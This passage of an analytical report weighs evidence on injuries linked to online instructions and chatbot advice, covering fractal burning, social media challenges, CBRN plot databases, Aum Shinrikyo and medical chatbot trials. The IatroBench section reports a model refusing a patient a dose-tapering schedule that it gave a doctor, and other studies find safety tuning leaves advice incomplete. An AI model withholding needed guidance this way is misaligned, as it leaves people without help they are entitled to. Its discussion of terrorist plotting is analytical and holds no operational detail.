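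By July 2026 only about 70 hospitals were contributing to NEISS, and 14 states had none, according to CPSC (2026). The agency plans to have a replacement, NEISS-R, fully running by early 2027. It will draw on electronic health records from 100 hospitals across all 50 states and should raise the number of records from about 400,000 a year to 2 million, according to Foley & Lardner's *CPSC Announces Updated National Electronic Injury Surveillance System* (2026). That could make rare accidents much easier to find. However, four Democratic lawmakers have asked CPSC to pause the project, partly over patient privacy, and hospitals can decline to take part. Trends may also be harder to interpret for a few years, since a jump in some type of injury in 2027 could come from the new method rather than a real increase.

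Funding for poison centers fell by 8% in real terms between 2011 and 2024. America's Poison Centers says this decline threatens round-the-clock service but doesn't claim that it has made the data less complete.

### Deaths from fractal burning

The best-documented deaths linked to online instructions come from fractal burning, in which hobbyists use high-voltage electricity to burn branching patterns into wood. The American Association of Woodturners' *Fractal burning has killed and could kill you* (2021) collects several years of the association's warnings. In August 2017 the association knew of at least two recent deaths. By February 2019 it knew of at least six since 2017, and by July 2021 it knew of 30 in all. Wisconsin Public Radio later reported the association's count as at least 33. *Fractal wood burning remains a potentially lethal recreational activity* (Byard and Langlois, 2025)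 gives a total of 35, most of them men in the United States.

These numbers are minimums and a poor guide to the trend. In *Death Due to Fractal Wood Burning*, Campbell, Nizamani and colleagues (2020) searched online news for accidents between July 2016 and January 2020 and found reports of 25 victims, 20 of whom died. Either most of those deaths happened in the last year of that period, or the association had missed many of them. The later slowdown is equally uncertain, because Byard and Langlois took their total from earlier publications.

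Campbell and colleagues treated one survivor, a man with deep burns to his neck, chest and arms who needed several operations. Pumiglia, Bettencourt and colleagues (2021), in *Shocked Though the Heart and YouTube Is to Blame*, report four severe injuries treated at one institution and attribute the technique's growing popularity to video tutorials.

Online material is strongly linked to the hobby as a whole, but less clearly to most of the deaths. Fractal burning was new, and the woodturners' association saw it spread as demonstrations and instructions for building the equipment multiplied on YouTube. Few hobbyists would have thought of it unaided. But we seldom know what a particular victim had watched or read. One exception is a Wisconsin man who died the first time he tried it. His wife said they had watched videos about the technique together and neither had realized it was dangerous,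 according to Woodworking Network's *Fractal burning kills another and severely injures three more*.

Inexperience doesn't explain all the deaths. The victims include people who had used the technique before and an electrician with many years in the trade. In one of the two deaths that Byard and Langlois examined, investigators found planks with the finished pattern near the woman's body. She had produced what she set out to make, so her attempt hardly counts as a failure under the definitions used so far, and her death belongs in Hs in the formula for expected harm.

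Fractal burning is also a difficult case for the view that fuller guidance prevents injuries. In 2017 the woodturners' association listed precautions for people determined to try it, but warned that even following all of them could not guarantee safety. It pointed out that turners had learned the dangers of a lathe over many years, while nobody had worked out safety standards for fractal burning. A convincing reason to stop is the most useful thing an answer can include when no reliably safe method exists.

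### Injuries from social media challenges

A social media challenge is an activity that people copy from a post, often filming themselves and daring others to follow. Nationwide Children's *Risky Social Media Challenges* (2026) notes that some are harmless but others have led to burns, lung problems, head injuries and deaths.

Hospitals sometimes see a sudden cluster of injuries from one online trend. *High-velocity trauma by social media* (Sennert, Schoof and colleagues, 2026) describes eight children aged 12 to 14 who arrived at a Hamburg hospital within ten days in December 2024. All had taken part in the "Superman challenge", in which friends throw someone into the air. Six had broken bones and two had only bruises or grazes. The timing and the shared activity make the link to the trend convincing. A hospital that saw only one such child would find it much harder to distinguish the case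 from an ordinary fall, and an injury-tracking system built around consumer products might miss it because the challenge doesn't involve one.

NEISS recorded injuries from the Milk Crate Challenge of 2021, in which people tried to walk over a stack of crates. NEISS has no code for milk crates, so Forrester, in *Social Media in Real Life*, searched the written accounts for fragments of the words. He found 40 milk crate injuries that year and attributed 12 to the challenge, nine because the account named it and three because the account described something that matched. One of the 12 patients was admitted to the hospital, and none died.

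Forrester did not turn the 12 cases into a national estimate. CPSC considers an estimate unstable if it is based on fewer than 20 records or is below 1,200 injuries. The 174 leg and foot injuries in his main analysis represented about 8,100 nationally, or about 47 per record. At that rate, the 12 cases would represent about 560 injuries, but the true figure could be very different. Sennert and colleagues cite an earlier report that the same challenge nearly exhausted emergency resources in Baltimore. Both findings could be right, because a national sample can easily miss a local surge.

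Sometimes the evidence linking an injury to online instructions is what the patient told the doctor. *A New Spectrum of Self-Injuries* (Laghmiche, Dupire and Franck, 2024) describes two girls, aged 9 and 15, who hurt themselves trying challenges related to TikTok videos. The younger girl had a second-degree burn on her hand. Such accounts are good evidence of what happened to an individual child, but they provide almost no evidence of how often these injuries happen.

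Dangerous dares also existed before these platforms did. The CDC attributed 82 deaths in the years up to 2008 to one strangulation game and has made no comparable count since, according to The Dallas Express' *These Deadly Social Media Trends Are Still Active and Killing Children* (2026). Unlike a chatbot's answer, a challenge comes with an audience and pressure from friends, which may matter more than the instructions. Challenge injuries therefore show that online material can prompt people to try something dangerous, but they are weak evidence about what happens when someone privately asks how to do a job.

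### Homemade explosives and pandemic remedies

In 2013 the Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry, a US federal health agency, published a review of homemade chemical bomb incidents in 15 states between 2003 and 2011. It found 134 incidents, 21 of which injured a total of 53 people. The count includes pranks and experiments, and the review doesn't establish how many of the makers had followed online instructions.

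During the COVID-19 pandemic, some people poisoned themselves with supposed remedies. Temple, Hoang and Hendrickson reported in 2021 that the Oregon Poison Center received calls that August about 21 people who had taken ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, to prevent or treat COVID-19. Six went to the hospital and none died. The callers explained why they had taken the drug, but the researchers did not trace where each of them had got the idea.

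The toll was far higher in Iran, where several hundred people died in early 2020 after drinking toxic alcohol while rumors circulated on social media that alcohol protected against the virus. The rumors probably contributed to many of these deaths. But some of the victims may have been drinking for other reasons, and the death count doesn't show how many believed the alcohol would protect them.

US poison centers also recorded about 20% more exposures to cleaners and disinfectants in the first three months of 2020 than in the same months of 2019. CDC noted that the rise coincided with the pandemic but said it could not prove a connection from the data. Many of the people exposed were probably just cleaning more than usual.

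### Why are more teenagers overdosing on an allergy medicine?

A recent rise in poison center cases shows how hard it is to infer a cause from a trend. Diphenhydramine, an ingredient in common allergy and sleep medicines such as Benadryl, can be fatal in large amounts. America's Poison Centers counted 10,068 diphenhydramine cases among teenagers in 2024 and 13,284 in 2025, an increase of 31.9%. Teenage cases involving any substance rose by only 5.1%, so a general increase in calls can't explain the rise in diphenhydramine cases.

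The rise continued in 2026, with 7,292 cases in the first half of the year, nearly double the number a year earlier. This figure covers only cases in which diphenhydramine was the sole substance, so it isn't comparable with the annual totals. Over the same period, social media users were posting about taking too much of the drug. ABC News' *Amid social media challenge, calls to poison centers for Benadryl among teens* (2026) reported that three children in Connecticut had died of apparent overdoses within two months, and that state officials could not confirm a connection with the challenge.

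America's Poison Centers says the increase appears to come from teenagers taking the drug to get high, but its own figures give this only limited support. It links 13.7% of the 2026 cases, or about 1,000, to intentional abuse. The total nearly doubled, which implies around 3,500 more cases than in the first half of 2025. Even if every abuse case was new, abuse would account for less than a third of the increase.

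The explanation could still be right if many teenagers hid their reasons or staff recorded their cases under another heading. But some of the increase could come from suicide attempts, which poison centers classify separately from abuse, and news coverage may have led more parents and doctors to call. Even a confirmed case of abuse doesn't show that the teenager had seen a video. To establish that, someone would have to ask and record the answer in a form researchers could count.

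Similarly, if poisonings rose after a new chatbot came out, the timing would be a reason to investigate but would not show that the chatbot caused the rise.

### Nobody counts the people who were unhurt

The records give a rough minimum for the number of injuries but almost no information about the number of attempts, because people who follow a video and are not hurt have no reason to report it to a hospital.

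Byard and Langlois put the mortality rate from accidental shocks during fractal burning at around 71%, and it was 80% in the news reports that Campbell and colleagues found. Both figures cover only reported accidents, so they don't show that most people who try fractal burning die. A death is also much more likely to make the news than a shock that the person survives.

The risk of dying from the technique can't be calculated because nobody knows how many people have tried it. To use two invented totals, 35 deaths would mean that about one in 290 people died if 10,000 had tried it, or about one in 29,000 if a million had. The risk per attempt would be lower, since many hobbyists repeat the technique dozens of times.

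The review of homemade chemical bombs comes closer to giving an injury rate, because it includes incidents in which nobody was hurt. About 16% of its incidents caused an injury. The share of all attempts that caused an injury was probably lower, because the review includes only incidents that came to official attention, and officials were less likely to learn of a device that hurt nobody.

The number of views a video gets doesn't show how many people tried what it depicts. *A content analysis of the Orbeez® Gel Blaster injury challenge on TikTok* examined 125 videos of a 2022 challenge in which people shot water beads at others. Together the videos had more than 255 million views, but one person can account for many views, and most viewers presumably never fired a shot. The people at risk also included the targets, who may not have seen any of the videos.

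Not knowing how many people tried matters much less for measuring total harm than for testing whether fuller guidance prevents injuries. The death toll is 35 however many people tried, but injury records alone can't show whether fuller guidance makes injury less likely.

The number of attempts is hard to estimate from surveys when the behavior is rare. In May 2020, the CDC surveyed 502 adults in the United States about how they were protecting themselves from COVID-19, and 4% said they had drunk or gargled a cleaning or disinfecting product. Across all American adults, that would have been about ten million people. Litman, Rosen and colleagues later ran a similar survey with checks for careless or dishonest answers. Most of the people who claimed to have swallowed such products failed the checks, and after removing unreliable answers, the researchers found no good evidence that anyone in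 their sample had done it.

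## Whether failure ends the danger in deliberate attacks

Unlike hospital data on accidents at home, records of deliberate attacks include many attempts that hurt nobody, because police investigate failed attacks and researchers catalogue them. These records can be used to test an assumption behind counting only completed harm, that an attacker who fails is harmless. The assumption would hold if failed attacks injured hardly anyone and the attackers then gave up or went to prison.

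### What counts as a failed attack

Terrorism researchers use "success" in a technical sense that has little to do with injuries. The *Terrorism and Targeted Violence (T2V) in the United States Data Codebook* comes from START, a terrorism research center at the University of Maryland that compiles several of the main databases. It counts an attack as successful if the attackers used their weapon, so a bomb that explodes in an empty building is a success. But an assassination succeeds only if the intended target dies, so a gunman who misses a politician and kills three bystanders has failed.

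START's Global Terrorism Database, which covers attacks worldwide since 1970, also defines success by an attack's immediate physical effects. An unsigned online analysis, *Global Terrorism 1970–2017*, reports that 88.9% of 181,691 incidents succeeded, which leaves about 20,000 failures. No published analysis seems to report how many of those failures injured someone. The database's main injury figure also combines perpetrators and victims, as Our World in Data's *Injuries from terrorist attacks* explains, so totals based on it don't separate injured attackers from injured victims.

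The high success rate partly reflects what the database leaves out. START includes an attack only if the attackers had at least set out to commit it, so someone who dies at home while preparing one may not appear at all. Plots that end early are common. START's *Comparing Failed, Foiled, Completed and Successful Terrorist Attacks* notes that in the United States, the authorities disrupt more jihadist plots than ever have a physical effect.

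### Chemical and biological plots

START's database of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) plots is more useful here because it also covers plots that never became attacks. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced an earlier version, called POICN, which has 517 events between 1990 and 2017 and includes only attackers with an ideological motive.

*A Global Picture of Non-State Actors and CBRN* (Ackerman, Binder and Iarocci, 2014) sorts events into three stages. The first runs from discussing an attack to trying and failing to obtain an agent, the second is possession without use, and the third is an attack. Of 88 events in the United States up to 2013, 35 stopped at the first stage, six at the second, and 47 were attacks. Nearly nine in ten of the plotters known to have obtained an agent therefore went on to use it. The true share may be lower, since someone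 who acquires an agent and then quietly loses interest is unlikely to be noticed.

More recent totals come from Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, which also describes a smaller, experimental database of criminal cases with no ideological motive.

| | Ideological cases, 1990–2024 | Criminal cases, mostly 2014–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All events | 593 | 71 |
| Attacks or attempted attacks | 284 | 48 |
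| People killed (minimum) | 546 | 64 |
| People injured (minimum) | 5,845 | 3,180 |

About 56% of the ideological attacks and attempts appear to have injured someone, and 65 of the 284, or 23%, are known to have killed someone. (Binder's report gives the 23% as 31.3%, apparently by mistake.) Counting only fatal attacks would therefore miss most of those that hurt people.

These figures still don't isolate the harm caused by failure. Binder groups attempted attacks with completed ones, and *UWT Program Lead Presents on Terrorist CBRN Plot Interdiction*, START's account of a 2024 talk, calls nearly the same group "successful attacks". Binder also doesn't separate injured attackers from injured victims, and gives no casualty figures for the 309 events that never reached an attack, so the totals could omit a plotter who was poisoned during preparations.

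Some criminal attacks did more damage than the attacker wanted. Binder found that high casualties were not always intentional and sometimes came from "ignorance or indifference towards potential outcomes". If someone means to frighten a business rival and instead sends a roomful of strangers to the hospital, the attack has failed but done more harm than intended. The formula for expected harm counts this damage in Hf, the term for injurious failures, and it could be larger than the harm the attacker had planned.

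### Plotters who try again

Plotters can also try again after a failed attempt. Binder identifies 32 CBRN plots that the plotters themselves abandoned, and at least 12 of these led to a plot with conventional weapons. In 2017, a cell in Sydney dropped plans for a chemical attack, tried and failed to bomb an aircraft, and was planning a chemical attack again when the authorities stopped it.

The usual formula for expected harm treats each attempt separately. Suppose instead that every attempt succeeds with probability s, and that an attacker who fails tries again with probability q. The chance of eventual success is then:

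s ÷ [1 − (1 − s) × q]

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success (s) and nobody tries again, an attacker's overall chance of success is 5%. It rises to 9.5% if half of those who fail try again after each failure, and to 34% if nine in ten do. The input values are invented, and the formula assumes that attackers learn nothing between attempts. Any learning would raise the results.

Binder suggests that a government might sometimes do better not to push plotters out of a chemical or biological plot, because they could turn to a conventional attack that is more likely to work. By the same logic, a chatbot's bad advice about an exotic weapon might protect nobody if the user gives up on that weapon and chooses a simpler one.

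In August 2017, an accidental explosion destroyed a house in Alcanar, Spain, where a jihadist cell was preparing an attack, and killed two of its members. Police at first thought it was an ordinary accident. The next day the survivors improvised, and their attacks in Barcelona and Cambrils killed 16 people. The explosion may well have prevented a worse attack, but it didn't end the danger from the rest of the cell.

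### What Aum Shinrikyo learned from failing

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, failed repeatedly before it killed large numbers of people. It experimented with several biological agents between 1990 and 1995 without success, according to Ackerman and Jacome (2018) in *WMD Terrorism*. In March 1995, its members carried out a chemical attack on the Tokyo subway. Ackerman and Jacome report 12 dead and more than 1,000 injured, while Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, reports 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured. The injury counts probably differ on whether they include everyone who went to a hospital afterward.

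The most detailed account is *Aum Shinrikyo: Insights Into How Terrorists Develop Biological and Chemical Weapons* (2011), a study led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary. According to NTI, Danzig's team interviewed key members of the cult, including some on death row. The chemical program had early failures too. In 1993 the cult twice tried and failed to kill the leader of a rival religious group, and the second attempt badly poisoned one of its own members. The second failure was dangerous in the sense used so far, but it did not end the program. In June 1994 the cult attacked a neighborhood in the city of Matsumoto, killing at least seven people and injuring hundreds. The Tokyo attack followed nine months later.

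The cult seems to have learned from failure in its chemical program, where it went from attempts that hurt only one of its own members to two lethal attacks in less than two years. In its biological program, five years of failure produced no usable weapon. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports Danzig's explanation that biological work requires "a hands-on feel", whereas a properly trained chemist can get further by following written procedures. This may mean that failure is useful only to people who can work out what went wrong. Danzig and his colleagues also found that repeated accidents in both programs did not discourage the cult from continuing.

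Aum is an extreme case because it had money, trained scientists, its own premises and several years to keep trying after failures. Most people who ask a chatbot about weapons have none of these, and a lone novice who fails may stop. But a chatbot might help them work out what went wrong. The UK AI Security Institute found that models were much better than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work, which is more worrying when someone is on a third attempt than when they have yet to begin.

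### Does failure get people caught?

The strongest reason to think that failure reduces the danger is that incompetent plotters attract attention. In *Beyond the Internet* (2010), the political scientist Michael Kenney argues that manuals and websites rarely replace practice, much as Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel do for biological weapons. He adds that militants who rely on the internet and lack experience make mistakes that often expose them before they can hurt anyone.

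On this view, a person who got partway with a chatbot's help may be easier to catch than one who never started, because they have bought things, contacted people and perhaps had an accident that the neighbors noticed. Partial uplift would then have a benefit that the formula leaves out, since it would turn some private intentions into plots that police can find.

START's records offer some support. In the 2024 talk, Binder said chance encounters with the police had revealed a high proportion of CBRN plots, while informants and undercover operations had revealed relatively few. *CBRN Terrorism Interdictions (1990-2016) and Areas for Future Inquiry*, which analyzes the POICN data, found that successful interventions often came from searches and surveillance. Binder thinks published accounts understate the role of surveillance, because it probably provided the tip for some of the recorded searches.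 These findings don't establish that the plotters' mistakes gave them away, and they don't cover people who failed without anyone noticing.

The argument has a serious gap because some failures go unnoticed. Aum's biological attacks had so little effect that the authorities did not recognize them as attacks at the time, and the attacks therefore gave police no reason to intervene. The failure in Alcanar was impossible to miss, but police did not understand it soon enough. Exposure is most likely to end the danger when the failure is conspicuous, someone interprets it correctly, and nobody else in the group is ready to carry on.

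Lack of expertise doesn't reliably protect against deadly attacks either. Binder's database of individual attackers includes 12 people whose attacks each killed at least five people, 203 in total. All 12 had criminal rather than ideological motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. Kenney could reply that 12 is a small share of the 541 people in the database, and that some simple attacks need little practical knowledge. Both points are fair, but they limit his argument to attacks that are hard to carry out.

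### Two attackers and their chatbots

In 2025, US officials linked chatbots to two attacks. Neither is a clear example of failure, and officials have not established how much difference the chatbot made in either case.

On January 1, Matthew Livelsberger, an Army Green Beret, shot himself in a vehicle outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before it exploded. Seven people nearby had minor injuries, according to Fortune (2025). The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported that, according to police, he had asked ChatGPT a series of questions about explosives on December 27, the day before he rented the vehicle. The sheriff, Kevin McMahill, called it the first case he knew of on US soil in which ChatGPT was used "to help an individual build a particular device", as quoted by MPR News (2025).

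It is well established that Livelsberger asked the questions, but much less clear what the answers added. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activities, according to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the availability of the information matters because it bears on what he could have done without the model. He was an experienced soldier and may have needed little help. When police described the searches, they had not yet determined what set off the explosion, so they could hardly have traced it to a particular answer.

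It is also hard to say whether he failed. His notes called the explosion a stunt meant as a "wake up call" (Fortune, 2025), and officials said his writings showed no intent to kill anyone else (Carrier Management, 2025). If that was his aim, he largely achieved it. An analyst who assumed he wanted mass casualties would record the same event as a failure that injured seven people.

On May 17, Guy Bartkus died when he bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The Korea Daily's *Korean American Charged in Palm Springs Bombing, Supplied 270 Pounds of Explosives* reports that four other people were injured. *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025) reports that the explosion gutted the clinic, but it was closed at the time and no embryos were damaged. Bartkus opposed human procreation and may have hoped to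 destroy the embryos. If so, he failed, but he still injured four people.

The evidence about a chatbot comes from a federal complaint against Daniel Park, whom prosecutors accused of supplying materials for the bomb. Fox News says Park used the chatbot, but the Los Angeles Times (2025) says the complaint describes research by Bartkus, three days before Park arrived for a two-week visit in late January. Either way, the alleged research took place more than three months before the attack, and prosecutors say the two men then ran experiments together in Bartkus's garage. That fits Kenney's view that people need practice as well as instructions, though a chatbot may still have helped them begin.

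Park died in federal custody the month he was arrested, KIRO 7 reported, so no court will test the allegations against him. A trial might have revealed the conversations and let experts compare them with what the men already knew.

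## Whether chatbot advice is safer than what people used before

Nobody could say how much a chatbot had added to what the attackers in Las Vegas and Palm Springs already knew. With everyday health questions, researchers can test this by giving some people a chatbot and letting others use whatever they normally would. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026; preprint 2025) reports a randomized trial that did this. People with a chatbot did no better than people without one, even though the chatbots did well when tested on their own.

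### A trial with 1,298 members of the public

The participants were adults in the United Kingdom. Each read one or two of ten scenarios and imagined being the person in them who falls ill at home. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

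Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all leading models when the trial ran in late 2024. The control group could use any source they liked. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service site.

About 43% of all responses gave the right course of action, with no significant difference between the control group and any chatbot group. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. The chatbot groups did worse at naming a relevant condition, which fewer than 34.5% of their responses did. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher in the control group, which implies that a little under half of its responses did so. U, the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it, was therefore about 1 for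 choosing what to do and about 0.7 for naming a relevant condition.

The models did much better when Bean and colleagues gave them the full scenario and asked them the same questions. On average, the models chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time and almost always named a relevant condition, but most of this knowledge was missing from the participants' answers.

| Where a relevant condition appeared | Share of cases |
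|---|---|
| In the model's answer, when given the whole scenario | 94.9% |
| Somewhere in its conversation with a participant | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
| In the participant's final answer | Under 34.5% |

Some of the information was lost because people left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with an incomplete description, though in seven of those the person mentioned more symptoms later. More information was lost when people chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions that participants then listed, 39% were correct, which is barely better than if they had chosen from the suggestions at random.

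The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. If the second person had really had such a bleed, following the advice could have been fatal.

Nobody in the trial was ill, and someone in pain might describe their symptoms more fully, or might panic and describe them worse. The models are also two years old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical tests but doubt that this will necessarily help the people using them. They have some evidence for this. Simulated patients played by another model got better results than the real participants, and those results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. A high score for a 2026 model working alone, or with a simulated patient, therefore doesn't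 show that the gap has closed.

Doctors seem to benefit more from a chatbot than the public does. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized study in which 101 US physicians wrote treatment plans for difficult cases. The physicians wrote better plans with GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources, but they often left out good recommendations from the model and still scored below leading models working alone. Medical training may have helped them use the answers, though they also had complete written cases and a much newer model than the public did.

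### What the advice leaves out

Wu and colleagues also tested the models' advice for both kinds of error. They took 100 cases from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, changing details to protect patients' privacy. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions on a nine-point scale. Recommending an action rated 3 or lower was an error of commission, and leaving out one rated 7 or higher was an error of omission. An error counted as potentially severe only if all three physicians who rated that action agreed.

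The 20 recent models and four specialized medical tools made potentially severe errors in between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases. The medical tools, which look up published sources before answering, did best. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. This is much stronger evidence than the small tests of older models described earlier. Omissions are also harder for the reader to notice because, as Wu and colleagues write, "a trusted answer that is incomplete looks identical to one that is comprehensive."

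Their automated grader was strict, though, and often counted a step as missing if the model had implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counseling and follow-up. A doctor reading the advice might fill in those steps without thinking, but a patient might not, so the strict standard is arguably right for advice to the public.

Wu and colleagues also calculated that doing nothing would have been a potentially severe error by the doctor in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any model. This is a good argument for chatbots where the alternative is no medical advice, but it doesn't show whether they are safer than a search engine or a nurse on the phone. It also depends on the patient already having a problem that needs attention. Doing nothing is usually the safest choice for a hazardous task that someone could leave alone, such as rewiring a plug.

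Patients may get less complete advice than doctors. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) has 60 medical scenarios in which a model's caution could conflict with what the patient needs, and it presents some of them to the models twice, once as a patient and once as a doctor. In one pair, a patient is about to run out of a prescribed medicine that is dangerous to stop suddenly and cannot get an appointment in time. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the doctor a schedule for reducing the dose but refused to give the patient one. It did warn the patient about stopping suddenly, list signs of an emergency and suggest several ways to get more of the medicine.

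All five models that Gringras could compare in this way gave patients less complete answers, by an average of 0.38 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Opus scored 0.16 out of 3 for harmful statements (about 5% of the maximum) and 0.79 out of 4 for harmful omissions (about 20%), so a test that measured only harmful statements would have missed most of the problem.

However, the size of the problem depends on the scorer. Opus produced those scores itself, following a detailed protocol. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, found no harmful omission in 87% of the responses where Opus had found one, and its scores for patients and doctors differed by an average of 0.22. Two physicians using Gemini's scoring guide agreed with Gemini about as well as they agreed with each other. Gringras attributes the disagreement with Opus to the guide, which treats a refusal as nearly harmless if it refers the patient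 to help they can use. That seems reasonable when the help is a free poison line that answers within minutes, but less so when the patient has already tried the obvious places. Gringras also chose scenarios that had made several models overcautious, so the scores don't describe ordinary conversations.

Only one of these studies of omissions compared a chatbot with something patients would otherwise have read. Abanmy, Al-Ghreimil and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT in delivering patient instructions for medications*, asked pharmacy experts and trainees to compare ChatGPT's advice on three medicines with standard patient leaflets. They mostly judged the advice correct, but the experts found nearly all of it incomplete. It left out information such as drug interactions and what to do about a missed dose. The comparison unfairly favored the leaflets because they also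 served as the standard of correctness. The model tested, ChatGPT 3.5, is also long out of date.

Making a chatbot more careful can make its advice less complete. *A cross-sectional evaluation of Large Language Model answers to dental questions* reports that instructions to avoid harmful answers also made the advice less useful to patients. An evaluator who measured only harmful statements would have seen an improvement.

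### How urgent is it?

For someone ill at home, the most important omission may be the advice to go to a hospital. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT Health treated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were, a finding which the *eClinicalMedicine* editorial cited. They wrote 60 short cases and tested each in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race and sex.

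The 52% comes from only four cases, which described just two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and a complication of diabetes. ChatGPT Health erred in 33 of 64 responses to these cases, and 28 of the 33 errors involved asthma. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies, such as stroke, it made no such errors in 128 responses. It also erred toward caution, telling 65% of people who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, though it sent none of them to an emergency department.

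Ramaswamy and colleagues found that reassurance from family or friends affected the advice, but only in borderline cases. The share of responses that changed rose from 3% to 13% when reassurance was added. Only slightly more than half of all changes were toward less urgent care, and most stayed within what doctors considered acceptable.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same four emergencies to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They changed the wording of the case and the form of the answer. The original test had required the chatbot to choose one of four letters and forbidden it to ask questions.

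| How the test presented the emergencies | Rated less urgent than they were |
|---|---|
| Original wording, with a lettered choice | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message, with a lettered choice | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message, with a free answer | 50% |

The free answers scored worst, but every one marked as an error told the patient to get care the same day. The scale had no category for same-day care, so these answers were scored as care within 24 to 48 hours. Many free answers also told the patient to check something and go to the hospital if the result was bad, which can be sensible in a conversation but is hard to score as a single recommendation. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. But the newer models still missed about one in six emergencies in the original format, and a same-day appointment may be too late for someone struggling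 to breathe.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a 2026 study of chatbot answers about breathing problems, found large differences between models. On high-risk questions, ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency in 8% of its responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. The developers of all three models have since released newer ones.

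Most of these tests stop after one answer, so they can't detect a chatbot that gives good advice and then abandons it. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes tests of health chatbots in South Africa, Kenya and India in which simulated users continued the conversation. The chatbots correctly identified emergencies but then backed down. This gives some support to poison specialist Craig Smollin's warning that answers can drift from safe to unsafe. However, Bean and colleagues found simulated users to be a poor guide to real people, and the developers corrected the problem before releasing the new safety features.

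### Can models spot a hazard?

Outside medicine, the evidence is mostly about whether models recognize dangers. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models on laboratory safety. GPT-4o did best on the written multiple-choice questions, with 86.55% right. But when the models were given a description of a realistic laboratory and asked to list the hazards, none scored above 70%. They were better at naming common hazards than at saying what people might do wrong or which accident was most likely. A novice probably needs the second kind of warning more.

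Longer answers partly explain the scores. GPT-4o-mini came first on the hazard lists because it named more hazards, and it lost its lead over GPT-4o when Zhou and colleagues limited every model to the same number. Listing everything that could go wrong raises a model's score, but it could make a reader miss the one warning they need.

All those models are now old. A newer test of laboratory decisions, *LabOPBench* (2026), includes 21 questions on experimental safety. GPT-5.5 scored highest on these, at 50.8%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 40.5%. The results suggest that laboratory safety was still difficult for leading models in the first half of 2026. The lower scores don't mean that models have become worse, because the questions are different and there are few of them.

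Models seem to do better with ordinary accidents. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark uses short scenarios based on hospital injury reports from NEISS, the US injury surveillance system. The first version, described in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), included questions from the point of view of a bystander who might prevent the injury. The second version, described in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), has 319 text scenarios based on 2023 reports, including one in which a three-year-old has taken a pill from a grandmother's pill case. A model has to choose the most likely injury from four options, rate its severity, and judge whether a proposed action would make things better or worse.

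GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, the leading models of September 2025, identified the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at predicting the effects of an action, with best scores of 74% for whether it would raise or lower the risk and 66% for how severe the injury would be afterward. Giving instructions depends more on predicting these effects, since a chatbot helping with a repair has to work out what each step will do.

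The test is also easier than real life because Jindal and colleagues removed scenarios on which the human raters disagreed and told the models to look for a danger. Someone asking how to fix a lamp doesn't usually ask what might injure them. Models scored high on the multiple-choice questions in *LabSafety Bench* but lower on open lists, which suggests that a model that would recognize a hazard if asked may still leave it out of the instructions. Neither benchmark tests whether a user would do better with a search engine or a manual.

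### Studies that found no harmful advice

Several evaluations of newer models are reassuring. Bilgiç and Karacan (2026), in *Clinical Safety and Reliability of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5.3, Gemini 3.1 and DeepSeek R1 on 25 questions about hemorrhoids, including some in which the patient proposed something risky. Hemorrhoids are a useful test because bleeding can also be a sign of cancer, so false reassurance could delay a diagnosis. None of the answers contained directly harmful advice or would have caused a substantial delay. GPT-5.3 got full marks on every question. DeepSeek scored lowest, partly because its answers were sometimes more alarming than the situation justified.

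The two surgeons who scored the answers also wrote the questions, and they decided each score together, so nobody can check how often they would have disagreed. The sample is also too small to rule out rare errors. A model that gave harmful advice in one out of nine answers would still have about a 5% chance of answering all 25 questions without giving any.

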